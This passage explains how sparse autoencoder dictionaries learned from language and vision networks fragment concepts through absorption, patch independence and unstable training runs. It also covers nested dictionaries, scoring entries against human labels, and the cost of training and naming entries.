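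Chanin and colleagues' evidence from real networks comes from language models. In Gemma-2-2B, one entry seemed to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on the word "short". An entry for "short" was active instead. It was only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first entry, but about five times as active. Switching off the "short" entry significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but not after the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from that entry.

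Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measure used probably undercounts absorption, because it only counts cases where the general entries are completely inactive and a single other entry dominates. The measure also fails in Gemma's later layers. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a newer version that is more reliable across layers because it directly measures each entry's contribution to a linear classifier.

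### What absorption does to a map

In an image, absorption leaves a gap in the general concept's map where the specific concept appears. The grid below shows a horse and a dog. A marks positions where the "animal" entry is active, and d marks positions where only the "dog" entry is active.

```
.  .  .  .  .  .
A  A  A  .  .  .
A  A  A  .  d  d
A  .  A  .  d  d
```

Animals cover twelve positions and the "animal" entry marks eight of them, so its IoU is 0.67. Lowering the activation threshold doesn't help, because the entry's value on the dog is zero.

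Over a whole dataset, the loss of accuracy depends on how many kinds of animal have their own entries. If dogs make up a quarter of all animal area and only they are missing, an otherwise perfect map scores 0.75. If specific entries also replace the general one for cats, birds and horses, and the four groups make up 90% of the area, the score drops to 0.10. The remaining "animal" entry would respond only to other animals, such as otters and hedgehogs, and an automatic method might well name it after one of them.

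Learning a dictionary doesn't change the network. The dog's activation still contains the "animal" direction, so a concept vector fitted to the original activations could still find the dog. A poor map from a dictionary entry is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the general concept.

### Tests on vision networks

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested for absorption in dictionaries trained on visual data. They linked general "parent" entries to specific "child" entries and measured, among other things, how often the parent is active when the child is:

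P(parent active | child active)

This value is 1 in a perfect hierarchy, but 0 for the animal and dog entries in the grid. They also looked for soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger, by measuring the correlation between the parent's activation and that of its most active child. A high activation threshold can turn soft absorption into complete absorption, since the weakened values fall below it.

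Grandien and colleagues conclude that current dictionaries contain what is needed for sensible hierarchies, but that both forms of absorption systematically make those hierarchies worse. This is the most direct evidence that the problem extends beyond language models. The evidence is based on which entries are active together, not on overlap with labelled regions, so it doesn't measure how large the holes in a typical map are.

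They judge how general an entry is by its monosemanticity score, which is high if the images that activate the entry resemble one another. This measure is less reliable than their absorption measures, which don't use the score. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that the average score hardly differs between trained dictionaries, untrained ones and random activations.

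### Holes from treating every patch separately

Large regions can also break up for a reason unrelated to hierarchy. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) shows maps for grass, ceilings, staircases and paintings in which a dictionary entry is active on some patches of a region and inactive on their neighbours. The network is DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels.

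They trace this partly to the loss, which sums an error and a penalty computed separately for each patch. Shuffling the patches of every image, along with their entry values, would leave the total loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't favour a connected region of sky over the same number of scattered patches. Yet neighbouring patches in DINOv2 carry more information about one another than randomly chosen patches from the same image do.

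Their remedy, Spatial-SAE, divides each entry's value into a smooth part s, which should change little between neighbouring patches, and a local part r for edges and small objects. For the smooth part, the loss includes

(μ / 2) Σ w_ij ‖s_i − s_j‖²

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring patches and w_ij is the weight of each pair. If each patch has four neighbours and all weights are 1, a single zero surrounded by ones adds 4 to the sum, so holes now have a cost. A matching term discourages the local part from spreading over whole regions.

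In tests on artificial data, where the true concepts are known, the method recovered them better than ordinary dictionaries in 288 of 300 settings. This probably overstates its advantage somewhat, because the data has the same division into smooth and local parts that the method assumes. On DINOv2, its entries matched concepts better and had more region-like maps under all four sparsity rules tested, but the reconstructions lost some accuracy, mainly in fine spatial detail. A preference for smooth maps should still help with sky, because training an ordinary dictionary does not reward filling the gaps. It won't necessarily help with absorption, since a dog can leave a smooth hole in the "animal" map.

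### Different dictionaries from the same network

Training again from a different random start can produce a different dictionary. Fel and colleagues measured this by pairing the entries from two runs so that the average cosine similarity between partners was as high as possible. The table shows their results for dictionaries of 2,000 entries on DINOv2.

| Method | Variance explained | Similarity between runs | Dead entries (fraction) |
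|---|---|---|---|
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 83.9% | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| TopK | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| JumpReLU | 89.9% | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.02 |

JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry. The two NMF methods are versions of matrix factorisation that also work on negative activations. A dead entry is one that is never active.

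Fel and colleagues take a similarity of about 0.5 to mean, roughly, that half the entries reappear in the second run and the rest are new. The average would be the same if every entry had partly changed. In both cases, a researcher who found an "animal" entry in one run couldn't count on finding it in the next.

Their archetypal dictionaries avoid this by building each entry from real activations. K-means first reduces the dataset to 32,000 typical activations, and every entry must be a weighted average of these, with no negative weights. The relaxed version in the table also allows each entry a small correction. It is nearly as stable as matrix factorisation and explains almost as much variance as TopK.

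The team trained the dictionaries on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, usually with five times as many entries as the layer has units (3,840 for DINOv2 and 10,240 for the convolutional network ConvNeXt). They also varied the size from 512 to 32,000 entries and measured how closely the best entry for each class matched the direction the classifier uses for that class. On ConvNeXt, ordinary TopK dictionaries scored 0.17 at both 512 and 32,000 entries, while the score for the relaxed archetypal version, with the loosest correction allowed, rose from 0.12 to 0.56. But most of the classes are specific, such as dog breeds, so this doesn't show that "dog" or "animal" has a better entry.

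In another test, the images were collages of four objects from a set of 9 to 20, and the dictionary had exactly one entry per object. TopK's accuracy was 0.81 to 0.83, depending on the network, and the relaxed archetypal version reached 0.94 to 0.96. TopK's accuracy is less impressive than it looks because, if all objects are equally common, always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% of the time with 20. A constant mask can likewise score well by always predicting that a concept is present.

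Making the dictionary more stable doesn't solve absorption either. The relaxed archetypal dictionary still uses TopK's sparsity rule, so it still frees one of its limited active entries by merging "animal" into "dog". Building entries from real activations might even encourage this, because an average of dog activations includes whatever dogs share with other animals.

### Large dictionaries for DINOv2

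A large dictionary can contain concepts that no labelled vocabulary would include. Among 16,000 entries for DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found one for the shadows of dogs, one for the edges of petals, and one that responds to barbers but not to their customers. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) presents a dictionary of 32,000 entries for the same family of networks and reports that different tasks rely on different kinds of entry, such as boundary entries for segmentation and depth cues for estimating distance.

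The entries that are important for classification include what the paper calls "Elsewhere" detectors, which implement a learned negation. An entry that is active away from an object can help recognise it and still have an IoU near zero with the object's mask. Some other entries have no clear location, and *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that showing the patches that activate them most may fail to explain them. *SALVE* (2025) shows saliency maps, which highlight the pixels an entry depends on, that pick out a church and a spaniel in a vision transformer, but a few selected examples don't establish how common such maps are.

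*Into the Rabbit Hull* also questions whether concepts are single directions. Its analysis of DINOv2 suggests that the activation at a position behaves like a mixture of typical examples, so a concept fills a region of activation space. Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed regions for a related reason, to handle categories that no single vector can separate from everything else. If concepts are regions, a dictionary of directions will tend to split a varied category even with perfect training.

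### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian dolls, try to protect general concepts by making parts of the dictionary work on their own. *CFM* (2026) describes one for CLIP, trained on the features of image patches. Its 8,192 entries form six groups, with about 66 entries in the first, 246 in the second and 4,448 in the last. In a nested dictionary of this kind, the loss includes a reconstruction error for the first group alone, another for the first two groups together, and so on:

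Σ_j ‖h − ĥ_j‖²

where ĥ_j uses only the entries in groups 1 to j.

The first group has only sixty-six entries, too few to cover breeds, so it has to represent dogs with a general entry such as "animal". If that entry stopped activating on dogs, the first group's error would rise, even if a later group had a perfect "dog" entry, so training now penalizes absorption. This protection is limited, because an entry in the fourth group can still stop activating on cases that an entry in the fifth covers, as long as the other entries in the first four groups reconstruct the activation well enough.

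*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a related method to learn coarse and fine concepts together, but it nests sparsity levels instead of groups. *CFM* reports that its dictionary explains about 73% of the variance and has fewer than ten dead entries. Dead entries are evidently a small problem here. The unexplained 27% is a larger one, because a concept that lies mostly in that part can't have a good entry.

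Results from independent tests of nested dictionaries have been mixed. In Klotz and colleagues' experiments with photographs of everyday scenes, entries in Matryoshka dictionaries responded to changes in the image less reliably overall than entries in the other three types. These reliability scores cover human labels in general, so nesting could still help with the broad concepts it is meant for.

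### Comparing entries with human labels

Klotz and colleagues trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries on CLIP and DINOv2, using one vector per image. They matched the entries to human labels for 312 bird attributes in CUB and for the objects in MS COCO. For each label, they tested the best single entry and groups of up to three. To build a group, they picked the entry that best fit the label, removed the images it accounted for, and picked another for the remaining images. They stopped if the combined F1 score no longer rose.

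Suppose dogs, cats and birds make up 40%, 30% and 20% of the images with animals, and each has a dictionary entry that is active on all of its images and no others. The dog entry alone has an F1 score of 0.57 for "animal", and the three entries together reach 0.95. If the animal images were instead divided equally among twenty kinds, each with its own perfect entry, three entries would reach only 0.26. Groups of entries beat single entries in all four types of dictionary, as one would expect if concepts had split across entries.

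Larger dictionaries are more likely to match a concept by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size. On CUB, the adjusted score was highest at 256 entries for Matryoshka, 512 for BatchTopK (which applies the limit K to a whole batch), 2,048 for TopK and 4,096 for JumpReLU. The peaks at small sizes may partly reflect how often entries can be active. The average CUB attribute appears in about 10% of images. With 32 active entries per image, the average entry is active on 6% of images in a dictionary of 512, but only 0.8% in one of 4,096.

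A matching entry may still depend on something that merely accompanies the concept. To check this, the researchers used an image editor to change one thing at a time, such as giving a bird a spotted breast or removing all the umbrellas from a street. They measured

(rise in activity of entries for the added attribute) − (rise for the removed one)

For MS COCO, they only removed objects, so they used only the second part. Matching scores on COCO grew with dictionary size and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 entries. The response to edits also rose at first, but then fell in the larger dictionaries of every type except Matryoshka. The extra entries therefore improved the statistical match but not the response to the object itself. On CUB, all the dictionaries matched labels much worse than ordinary linear probes fitted to each attribute.

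Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee understandable entries. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for 27 combinations of dictionary type, network and dataset, and all of them explained at least 89% of the variance. To test whether the entries were understandable, the team divided images into 4 by 4 grids and had a model describe each square in words. A language model then used the descriptions to infer what an entry responds to and predict its activity on other images. The average correlation between predicted and real activity ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

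Chiaburu and colleagues caution that poor descriptions could lower these figures, and a 4 by 4 grid shows only roughly where anything is. The scores had a correlation of 0.62 with those of human participants, but that comparison covers just 14 images. More generally, they found that the common measures of a good dictionary mostly don't agree with one another, so a dictionary that scores high on one may not score high on the others.

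### What a dictionary costs, and where the matching goes

Each dictionary covers one layer, so studying twelve layers would mean training twelve dictionaries. The DINOv2 model that Fel and colleagues studied has 768 values per position, so a dictionary with 32,000 entries needs about 49 million weights in its encoder and decoder. Training one of their dictionaries took 50 passes through ImageNet, or more than 12 billion positions.

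The dictionary entries then need names. Bouanani and colleagues applied their contrastive labelling to dictionary entries for CLIP as well as to convolutional filters, so methods for naming filters can also name dictionary entries. At LINE's speed, however, naming 32,000 entries would take 185 days on one machine. CLIP-Dissect would be far quicker.

Despite these drawbacks, dictionaries make some of the earlier problems easier. They don't depend on the network's coordinates being meaningful, so they can describe parts of a transformer where single units may be arbitrary. They can be trained without labels and in small batches, and they reconstruct activations better than matrix factorisation at the same sparsity. Sparsity also makes it manageable to score 38 million pairings of entries with Broden concepts, because a program can skip inactive entries just as it skips inactive filters.

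Someone who wants to find "animal" in a learned dictionary still has to match the concept to a long list of candidate entries. *ESSI* (2026) does this for an image generator with a method close to Network Dissection, but with automatic masks. It generates pictures of the concept, uses a segmentation model to mask the concept in each picture, and shrinks the mask to the layer's grid, counting a patch as inside if more than half its pixels are. It then looks for entries that separate the patches inside the mask from the others. A small or thin object can disappear from the grid because it may not fill more than half of any patch.

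A concept's match with a dictionary entry is also less permanent than its match with a filter, because the entry can change with the random initialization, the number of entries and the sparsity rule, even when the network stays the same. A low score for "animal" could mean that the network lacks the concept, that the dictionary has split it across several entries, or that entries for more specific concepts have absorbed it.

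A dictionary is therefore most useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label. A concept vector fitted to masks locates a known general concept more directly, and Klotz and colleagues' evidence suggests that supervised directions also capture known concepts better. If a researcher has to use a dictionary, it makes sense to score the union of several entries and to check whether the regions missing from an "animal" map are dog-shaped.
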